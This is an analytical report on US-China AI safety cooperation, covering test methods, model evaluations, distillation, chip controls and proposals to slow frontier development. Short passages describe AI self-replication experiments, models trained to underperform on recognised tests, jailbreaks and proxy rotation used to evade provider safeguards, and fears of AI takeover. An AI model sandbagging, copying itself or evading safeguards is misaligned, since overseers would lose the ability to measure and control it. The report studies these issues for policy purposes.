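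Neither laboratory has made a mistake. If the model always solves 8 of the tasks, solves each of another 24 half the time, and never solves the other 18, it will solve 20 on average with one attempt at each task (8 plus half of 24). With two attempts, it fails each uncertain task only a quarter of the time, so its average rises to 26, which is above the threshold. With four attempts, the average is 30.5.

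Statistics won't resolve the disagreement, because the usual 95% confidence interval only accounts for the chance variation that comes from using a limited number of tasks. The formula is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of tasks solved and *n* is the number of tasks. It gives about 26% to 54% for Maryland and 46% to 74% for Shanghai. An official might attribute the difference to chance because these ranges overlap, but if both laboratories used thousands of tasks, the ranges would narrow around different scores and no longer overlap.

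The testing protocol has to specify the number of attempts, and the right number depends on the threat. A criminal who attacks a hospital from abroad can usually try again, so several attempts are realistic. A single attempt makes more sense if the first failure would set off an alarm.

A shared protocol would still leave borderline cases, because 50 tasks are not many. The Maryland result, a range of 26% to 54%, is compatible with a true rate just above 50%. Narrowing the range to five points either side would take about 370 tasks, and ExploitBench has 41. The two governments could agree to treat a model as over the threshold whenever the top of its range is. Under that rule, the Maryland result would also lead to extra safeguards, and a developer that objected could pay for a longer test. NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use, and it would be good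 to adopt that practice before arguing over a threshold.

### Joint tests, and tests of the other side's models

Since 2024, allied governments have practiced testing models together through an international network of AI safety institutes that does not include China. In the first trial, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, a tendency to invent facts, and ability in several languages.

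A larger exercise in 2025 covered ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. Participants gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in five categories, including privacy and violent crime. Human reviewers and another AI model graded the answers. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI grader's reliability also varied by language. Testing only in English could therefore miss weaknesses that affect people who use the models in other languages. A third exercise, on AI agents, focused on testing methods because participants thought it was too early to draw conclusions about the models.

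The network removed "safety" from its name in December 2025 (China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, 2026) and has since published a list of key practices and open questions. The exercises are good evidence that institutes can compare methods on a model they can all download, but much weaker evidence that rivals could do so when a release or a sales ban is at stake.

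The American government has tested several Chinese models on its own. Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of them. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 in May 2026 using nine benchmarks in five fields, and combined the scores with a method from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty solves it half the time. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve over 90% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

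DeepSeek V4 is about two months behind American models by DeepSeek's own figures, and about eight months behind by CAISI's estimate. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built and keeps private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is more convincing because developers can't train on a private test and CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. But DeepSeek can't rerun PortBench, so Beijing has to trust CAISI's scores on it.

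CAISI's later evaluations put Chinese models closer to the American frontier. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December and had cyber skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. Kimi K3 did worse than the American models in July. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American model reached 28.5. On ExploitBench, it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The report does not name those American models, and Chinese officials could reasonably object to that omission.

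The July result soon went out of date. UK AISI had cautioned that its past measurements could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jump in closed models' cyber skills. On December 8, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model had done so. Moonshot's new model, released in October, matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. A US-China standard would therefore need a way to replace its tasks every few months.

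Chinese researchers have also tested American models. In December 2024, a team at Fudan University gave two open-weight models the tools to copy themselves and told them to do it. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B produced a separate working copy in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B did so in 90%. The team overstated the result by describing it as crossing a red line, since copying files on instruction is much easier than escaping from a guarded data center. But anyone could repeat the experiment, because both models' weights are public.

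In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory published a broader evaluation that tested American and Chinese models against its yellow and red lines. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. The cyberattack finding would be unsafe to rely on now, after a year and a half of rapid progress.

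The two countries don't have equal access to each other's models. CAISI could download DeepSeek V4 and run it on rented chips. American companies don't officially serve users in China, and MacCarthy reports that Chinese researchers reach American models through proxies abroad. Researchers who use a public service usually can't switch off its safeguards, so they may measure the filters more than the model. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers have argued for access to the systems they assess, and that Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology. A reciprocal exchange would have to address this imbalance, perhaps by starting with models that both sides can download.

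### What the two sides could exchange

In October, CAISI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which they marked for sharing without restriction. It sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling accidents during training and testing, including monitoring, shutting down undesired activity, and checking containment before an agent resumes work. It also defines an "SI control incident", roughly as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. The incident channel needs a definition, and Chinese officials could propose changes to this one.

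Experts have also done some of the work on vocabulary. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University published a joint glossary of AI terms in 2024 and updated it in January 2026. China Focus points out that no mechanism carries the glossary's definitions into NIST's work, and suggests liaisons between the expert dialogues and the two standards bodies, NIST and TC260. These liaisons would require few resources and would not commit either government to anything.

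The governments could also share the form of a test while keeping its contents secret, much as Singer suggests for red teams. Each country could build its own network of the same size as The Last Ones and set the same number of attempts and token budget. Both could connect the model to its tools with Inspect, UK AISI's free toolkit, which CAISI used to test DeepSeek V4.

Two secret tests might still differ in difficulty, but the countries could check this with the examination method. Each would run the same ten open-weight models through its own test and share only the scores. Since the models are identical, any difference in scores must come from the tests or from how each side ran them. If the tests rank the models in roughly the same order, the two sides can place their tasks on a common scale. They could then define the threshold as a certain distance above a named model, such as Kimi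 K3.1 Pro, without revealing any tasks. The method assumes that cyber skill is mostly one ability, which is only partly true. It also becomes less reliable for closed models that score far above these ten.

The main objection to sharing tests is that it would help a rival build the capabilities they measure. Developers improve models by training them on tasks that a computer can score automatically, and a good cyberattack test is a collection of such tasks. A Chinese laboratory that obtained the NSA's benchmark could train a model on it. Asia Society attributes the classification to a related concern, that a published threshold could reveal sensitive information about American cyber operations. Developers who know a test can also cheat on it more easily. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognize an emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted, and a developer could similarly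 train a model to perform badly on tasks it recognized.

These are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, and probably the better elicitation techniques too. A technique that raises a model's score from 40% to 60% would help an attacker as much as a tester, and might also improve a commercial product. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the number of attempts, the token budget or the rule for borderline scores, because no laboratory could train a model on those. Chinese developers also don't need an American test to learn that hacking skill is valuable, since Z.ai already publishes its scores.

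Biological tests call for more caution because the danger comes from third parties as well as from the rival. A test question about how to make a pathogen spread more easily could help a terrorist who saw it. The US government has handled a similar problem at home, where its nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for weapons risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The laboratories also worked with the company on filters for dangerous nuclear requests, and other developers are receiving the method through an industry group. An arrangement with China would have to cover less, perhaps only the categories tested and whether a released model passed. Neither government is likely to share scores for unreleased models, because each could use them to judge how far ahead the other was.

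## Open-weight models, distillation and chip controls

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026, is at the center of the disputes that most restrict a US-China agreement. Anyone can download it, including the criminals and terrorist groups that Bessent wants to keep away from powerful models. American agencies accuse Moonshot of training it partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Moonshot also had to build it under American chip controls, which Beijing wants loosened. The two governments could compare testing methods without settling these disputes, but they would struggle to agree on what to do about a model that scores above a threshold.

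### Models that nobody can recall

Bessent has aimed to keep powerful models from non-state actors since the May summit, and this was still on his agenda at a G20 finance meeting in North Carolina in late August, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). China has the same interest in principle, since a criminal could use such a model to attack a hospital in Wuhan as easily as one in Ohio. But the two countries' AI industries would have to do very different things to keep their models from non-state actors.

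A company that runs a model on its own servers can check its customers' identities, refuse particular requests and close an account after abuse. Moonshot can do none of this for downloaded copies of Kimi K3, and could only have controlled access to them by deciding not to publish the model. A rule restricting access would therefore require the leading American companies to check their customers, but the leading Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models. Brookings points out that Chinese developers release almost all their models openly, to embed them in other companies' technology at home and abroad. Beijing would see pressure to stop as an attempt to use safety talks to hold back its industry.

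A threshold might at first favor the Chinese companies. In July, a rule restricting any model that completed The Last Ones in more than half of its attempts would have applied to the best American models but not to Kimi K3. Chinese developers would reach the same threshold some months later, however, and lose their main way of distributing models, while American companies could keep selling to vetted customers.

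Washington is also in a weak position to ask Beijing to restrict open-weight models, because it doesn't restrict them itself. The 2025 AI Action Plan praised their "geostrategic value", and the voluntary testing process that Trump ordered in June covers only closed models, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the administration reportedly considered action against Chinese open models, but American technology companies objected. China's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) cites nearly 200 American startups that asked their government not to cut off their access. American companies therefore currently face more federal scrutiny before releasing a closed model than Moonshot faces before offering an open one to the same customers.

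Some signs suggest that Beijing might restrict open releases for its own reasons. At the launch of WAICO in July, Xi spoke first about openness but also said that AI must be "secure and controllable". The Center for American Progress reports that some experts took this as a hint that Beijing might limit open models if security problems arose. It also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm, which would achieve little if developers could still openly release models with those capabilities. But in September the Ministry of Commerce still said that China encourages open source, so a general ban seems very unlikely.

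A waiting period is more plausible. Z.ai has already tried a short one, withholding the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety evaluation. If every developer gave software companies early access to models with strong hacking skills, those companies could find and fix flaws before criminals had the models. Both industries could follow such a rule, but it would only delay what Bessent wants to prevent. A few weeks also wouldn't help against biological weapons, because people's vulnerability to them can't be fixed like a software flaw. For those, developers would have to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model or not publish it.

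### The distillation charge

American officials complained about distillation before Kimi K3's release. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April 23 memo to federal agencies in which Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) to copy American models. After the release, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory that named six Chinese companies.

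The agencies allege that, since at least late 2024, the companies have taken billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarize the claims about each company.

| Company | American models it allegedly used | What the agencies allege |
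|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek** | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Campaigns since late 2024 that fed the training of R1 and V3 |
| **Moonshot AI** | Claude, GPT, Gemini | Campaigns since mid-2025 for Kimi K2 and K3, including use of Fable 5 |
| **Alibaba** | Claude, GPT-5 | Better customer service and agents in its Qwen models |
| **MiniMax** | Claude, Gemini | A switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release |
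| **StepFun** | Claude, GPT-5 | Pooled employee accounts, used to improve coding and agents |
| **Z.ai** | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Billions of tokens, used to develop step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies also describe the method. Resellers known as "transfer stations" offer cheap access to American models and hide who the customer is. Software spreads the requests over many accounts and switches routes if a provider blocks one. Some prompts ask the model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. A student model learns more from such worked solutions than from answers alone.

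The American developers could check much of this detail against their own logs, but nobody else can because the logs are private. The evidence is weakest on Beijing's role. The agencies write that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that the agencies offer no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot alledgedly drew on 18 American models for Kimi K3, including Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, withdrew it on June 12 and started restoring it on July 1, so the public could use it for about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out. Developers usually need months to train a model of that size, so Fable 5 could have contributed only to the final stages. China's Ministry of Commerce made a similar point in July when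 it mentioned the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases. The timing is evidence against the claim that Kimi K3 is a copy of Fable 5, but not against the charge that Moonshot had been using older Claude and GPT models for a year.

China rejected the advisory the next day. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026), Mao told Washington to stop making "false allegations". The Ministry of Commerce gave a longer answer in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). It said the charge had no basis in fact or law, that developers everywhere use distillation, and that American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also objected to American user agreements that exclude whole regions, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to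 act against Chinese companies.

The ministry says both that the companies didn't do what they're accused of and that everyone does it. These claims could both be true if it means that the companies distilled only on an ordinary scale, but it hasn't said so. Its charge of double standards also ignores whether the developer gave permission. Chinese developers publish their models for others to use, as the ministry stresses, so an American company that trains on one is generally doing what the developer allows. Anthropic, by contrast, barred Chinese-controlled companies from its services last year.

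Still, breaking a user agreement is a commercial wrong, and most of what the agencies list, such as customer service and coding, is commercial too. The narrower security argument is that distillation could copy a dangerous skill from a model whose developer screens requests to one that anyone can download without those safeguards. Washington could raise that with Beijing as a shared problem, but it would have to show which dangerous skills had been copied, and the published summaries contain little about this.

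The agencies' proposed defense against distillation could interfere with a common testing standard. They advise developers to give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them, but to inform genuine safety researchers of any changes. Chinese researchers often reach American models through proxies, as MacCarthy reported, and a long series of test questions from a proxy account looks much like distillation. A laboratory in Shanghai might therefore receive weakened answers and underestimate how dangerous the model is. The two governments could avoid this by registering accounts for testers, but Washington would have to trust that nobody used those accounts to train a model.

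### Chips before and after Shenzhen

The United States has banned exports of the most advanced Nvidia chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. After the Beijing summit months later, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* reported that apparently none had shipped. The Commerce Department had reportedly issued some licenses, but Beijing was restricting purchases. China wants the controls loosened but also wants its companies to depend less on American chips, so it isn't clear how much Washington could get in return for allowing more sales.

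Greer said that the two sides did not discuss chip controls in Beijing in May. By September, looser controls were among Xi's main requests, according to Roytburg, but neither government listed any such concession on AI chips among the results of the September summit. In July, Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, had told readers to expect "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and no American compromise on technology, according to Asia Times. He was right about the chips, but the incident channel may prove more useful than he expected.

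The Commerce Department tightened the controls on November 16, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen. According to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), which relays a CNN report, the new rule restricts exports to data centers that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Iran and Russia. Earlier controls concentrated on where chips went, but this rule also covers who rents them, so an operator in Singapore could lose access to Nvidia chips because of its Chinese customers. The rule's reach depends heavily on how much computing officials consider "significant".

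American officials prepared for retaliation, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and an obvious one was to resume the ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals used in chips and weapons. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports that China's suspension of that ban was due to expire later that month. The wider trade truce has a deadline of January 10. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing blames the new rule on divisions inside the administration and sees Trump as its best hope of stopping more such rules. That would explain why Xi met him at the airport and hugged him that week.

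As far as is publicly known, the rule did not change after the summit. Bessent's Treasury was among the departments that helped draft it, according to China Money Network. Chinese officials are therefore discussing safety with a man whose department also works on limiting their access to chips, and they may reasonably wonder whether a restriction he proposes is meant to improve safety or to limit that access.

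The chip controls also worsen the disputes over distillation and open weights. A developer short of computing power has more reason to distill, and probably more reason to publish its weights, since customers can then run the model on their own chips. Washington may have good military reasons for the controls, but they encourage some of the behavior it complains about.

### The controls on Anthropic's models

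The administration has also restricted American models. On June 12, it used export control rules to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't immediately separate these users from everyone else, so it switched both models off for all customers, as it explained that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

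The order did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company said it had seen the technique used to find only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be set out in law and based on clear technical grounds. It said that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

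Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026). The department dropped the license requirement for Fable 5 on June 30, after Anthropic made security commitments, and access began to return the next day (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). OpenAI also agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6.

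An American official could cite this episode as proof that Washington accepts real losses to restrain its own companies. Officials in Beijing have reason to see it differently, because Anthropic had earlier given a version of Mythos to about 150 organizations in 15 countries to secure their software, and none were Chinese. Amodei also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Chinese officials fear someone could use Mythos against their country. A rule that limits the strongest hacking model to approved American users could look to them like an arms policy.

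### China's two conditions

On August 30, three weeks before the New York talks, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster China Central Television, published a long attack on Anthropic. Beijing often uses the account to signal official thinking. The post set two conditions for substantive talks. The two countries had to decide together what was a genuine security threat and what was only technological competition, and the United States had to prove that its rules were "equally effective against its own companies".

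The first condition is reasonable, but it is hard to apply to whole policies because frontier models are general-purpose. A model that writes better software can also write better cyberattacks, and the chips that train it can serve a bank or an air force. Each government can therefore sincerely cite security to defend almost any policy that helps its own industry. Washington says that chip controls protect it from a stronger Chinese military. In July, Xi warned against "overstretching the national security concept", according to Jewish World Review, and a Chinese scholar writing for Fudan University's CGAIG complains that the "small yard" of technologies that Washington restricts keeps growing.

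China also stretches the concept of security. Its industry ministry warned this summer that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' location and identity data to remote servers without their consent, which Chinese authorities called a backdoor. Alibaba then banned Claude internally, according to Tsinghua University's CISS, the center where Sun and Xiao work. Unauthorized data collection is a fair security complaint, but a company that has barred Chinese-controlled customers needs some way to recognize them, as does one trying to catch distillers. The behavior Beijing objected to may have been at least partly Anthropic's way of enforcing a rule that Washington considers a security measure.

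According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong describes the result as a paradox in which the harder each side seeks safety through a technological lead, the less safe both may become. This can happen even if neither is lying, because a lead that one country considers defensive looks threatening to the country behind.

The line would be easier to draw between capabilities than between policies. Officials will never agree on whether chip controls are about security, but they might agree that a model's ability to shut down a power grid without help is a threat and that its ability to answer customers' emails isn't. The Center for American Progress likewise recommends starting with a narrow definition and expanding it later. A useful check is whether a government would still want a restriction if it applied equally to its own companies. A ban on helping amateurs make pathogens passes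 this check, but chip controls fail it because Washington would never accept the same limits on American laboratories.

The post's second condition, posed as a question, was that the United States should first investigate its own companies, disclose how their "identification mechanisms" work, and submit them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress considers this condition mostly met already. That is too generous, although American practice has moved further than the post suggests.

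Washington has clearly restricted its own companies' releases, and its restrictions in June were more severe than any it has placed on a Chinese open model. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, though it is unclear whether the federal government is. Only an Illinois law will require independent audits. It takes effect in January 2027, but the audit requirement doesn't begin until January 2028. Disclosure is the weakest point. "Identification mechanisms" probably refers to how companies detect Chinese users, which they are reluctant to publish because distillers could use the information to avoid detection. If it refers to how the government decides which models are dangerous, that method remains secret.

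Secrecy undermines even the part that the United States has met. Beijing can see that Anthropic switched off two models, but neither Beijing nor Anthropic could tell what rule the company had broken or whether officials would apply it to a favored competitor. The administration could satisfy much of the second condition by publishing its grounds for restricting a model, which would also benefit American developers.

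Washington could fairly ask the same of Beijing. China's registration rules bind its own companies, but they mostly concern content and apply to services offered to the public inside China. They give little assurance about what a model such as Kimi K3 can do for someone who downloads it abroad. By its own test, China hasn't yet shown that it has equally effective rules on dangerous capabilities.

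### Whether the talks can leave these disputes aside

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want to keep chip controls, open-model policy and access to American models out of the talks. They particularly oppose a trade in which Washington would allow better chips and Beijing would restrict its open models, because it would tie cooperation on safety to the two most contested issues between the countries and lead each side to treat safety measures as concessions to trade. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants much tighter chip controls, also thinks the controls should stay separate from safety talks. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that distillation could wait for later meetings, after the two sides had built some trust.

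Events this autumn partly support them. Twelve days after the American agencies accused six Chinese companies, He and Bessent discussed AI in New York, and within another week both governments had agreed to the incident channel. The chip rule of November 16 didn't stop the Shenzhen summit. The two governments can evidently talk about safety while fighting over technology.

But they have only agreed to talk and to warn each other, which requires little of them. The CISS article warns that tit-for-tat restrictions could escalate and undermine the dialogue. Asia Society argues that competition over hardware and markets leaves any safety discussion open to doubts about intent, access and verification. These doubts would matter much more once test results had consequences.

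Suppose the two countries agreed that developers could offer models that scored above a certain level on hacking tests only to vetted customers. If open-weight models were exempt, criminals would use those. If they were covered, Chinese companies would have to give up their strategy of releasing weights openly, while chip controls continued to limit their ability to serve customers themselves. An American company could also follow the rule and still see a distilled version of its model appear online with no vetting. The two countries would then argue over each borderline test result and whose industry the rule was meant to hurt.

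There is a strong case for leaving the disputes over open weights, distillation and chips out of an agreement on a shared test method or an incident report. The case is weak for a limit on release, or on development, where the stakes are even higher. Neither government could sensibly sign a limit that didn't cover open weights. The agreement would also need at least a common rule on distillation for models above the threshold, which would be far easier to negotiate than a general settlement over intellectual property. It could probably leave out chips, as long as Washington didn't use a safety test to justify new chip controls. If Washington did, Beijing would have good reason to stop sharing test results.

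## Proposals to limit the pace of development

A limit on development would go further than a rule about testing or release, because a company that can't release a model may still train a stronger one and use it internally. Some of the dangers arise before release, when a model helps build its successor or breaks out of a test. Since the summer of 2026, many people inside the leading American companies have asked for a way to slow development, and the companies' leaders generally assume that China would have to take part.

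### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. It gained 1,324 signatures, according to Willison. The signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

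The letter's signers want the option to slow down later and do not ask anyone to slow down now. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this distinction the letter's main strength, because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger is. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks the letter plays down the risk. Fortune (2026) describes the wording as careful and slightly vague. The vagueness probably attracted signatures, but it gave Washington nothing specific to propose to Beijing.

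On the first evening, by one count, the signatories included 546 people from Anthropic (about 10% of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%). Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic cited its own research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. OpenAI was more cautious, saying only that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. It offered to help with work led by the US government.

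In June, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic said that a slowdown would require laboratories to be able to verify that their rivals had really slowed, so that nobody could "jump ahead in secret" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, had asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request, but no laboratory paused, and Lawfare attributes this to a lack of confidence among laboratories that the others would follow.

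Companies have briefly slowed down on their own. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause training. Center for American Progress reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety bars.

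### Amodei's plan

On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could be able to take over the entire internet. He thought spending an extra year or two on alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

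Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman quickly committed to the first step, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

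According to Lim and Kok, Amodei also warns in the essay that the United States and other countries would be in "grave danger" if China took the lead in AI. This belief makes the third step harder. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Washington could tolerate some Chinese cheating on an agreement unless a lead of a few months would be decisive, in which case even a small chance of cheating would be too much to accept.

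Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the US to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls, and to pass a law limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement. Parekh reports that under Amodei's proposal, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

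Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. It does look short, since Anthropic's researchers can presumably keep using the previous model in the meantime. A week later, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were verifiable and global, including China. Amodei had just called a pause infeasible, so he may not expect anyone to meet that condition.

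### The replies from Washington and Beijing

On September 8, before Amodei's first essay appeared, Bessent rejected a pause at a public event: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Three weeks later, the White House and the technology companies announced an accord on AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting the companies police themselves. Amodei says the accord also encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration therefore seems more willing to accept outside scrutiny than a slower pace.

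Chinese officials do not appear to have answered Bessent directly. Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) relays criticism of Amodei's essay, but the complaint in its headline is about his proposed curbs on China. A government could reject those curbs and still accept a slowdown that applied equally to both countries. Xi has demanded that AI stay under human control, but he has not said whether that would ever require developers to slow down.

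Fudan University's CGAIG, analyzing Anthropic's June proposal, concludes that a pause would require laboratories in both countries to act under the same conditions. It also describes the proposal as part of a safety narrative that Anthropic has long been building, so it doesn't treat the company as a neutral party. Some leading Chinese scientists support limits. In March 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers in a statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Both also signed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. They don't speak for the government, but their position is stricter than the 14 days Amodei proposed.

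The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to ask Beijing outright whether it was open to limiting the pace of development. It suggested they start with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and let the Chinese delegation ask questions. Its report proposed five outcomes for the September talks, and the two governments have achieved one of them, at least on paper.

| Proposed result | Public record by early December |
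|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Both governments agreed to an incident channel |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would call for slowing down | None published |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A further exchange promised for November, but not specifically on pacing |
| A joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public | None |
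| A joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control | Separate texts on AI's "risks and benefits" |

The definition draws on the first of China's two conditions for talks. The two sides may struggle to agree on it even if they try. According to Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, experts within China don't all mean the same thing when they talk about losing control of AI.

The research declaration would be easier because it doesn't depend on China keeping its word. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States could gain from publishing alignment research even if China published none, since Chinese developers might use it to make their open-weight models safer. But alignment research can also have commercial value, so companies would probably keep some of the most useful results to themselves. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as safety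 research and helped make chatbots good enough to sell.

### What inspectors would have to check

How hard a limit is to verify depends on what it restricts. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the two countries cap the gigawatts of new data centers they build. This cap would be relatively easy to check because satellites can detect large construction sites, but it would not apply to existing data centers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at MIRI, propose a much stricter agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban dangerous research and prohibit training runs above 10^24 computing operations, about a twentieth of the estimated figure for GPT-4 in 2023. Checking compliance with the training limit would take several steps.

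Inspectors would first have to count advanced AI chips to verify a limit on development. Only a few factories make these chips, so inspectors could compare the factories' output with buyers' records. The companies have those records, but no international register combines them, and China would have to open Huawei's supply chain to foreign inspectors. Chips sold in past years would be harder to count because many have changed owners.

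Inspectors would then have to locate the chips. Satellite images and electricity use reveal large sites but not small ones. Timing a chip's reply to a message from a trusted server can also show roughly where it is. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometers from the server. Nvidia announced software based on this idea in December 2025, but customers choose whether to install it. A chip that never connects to the internet can't be located this way.

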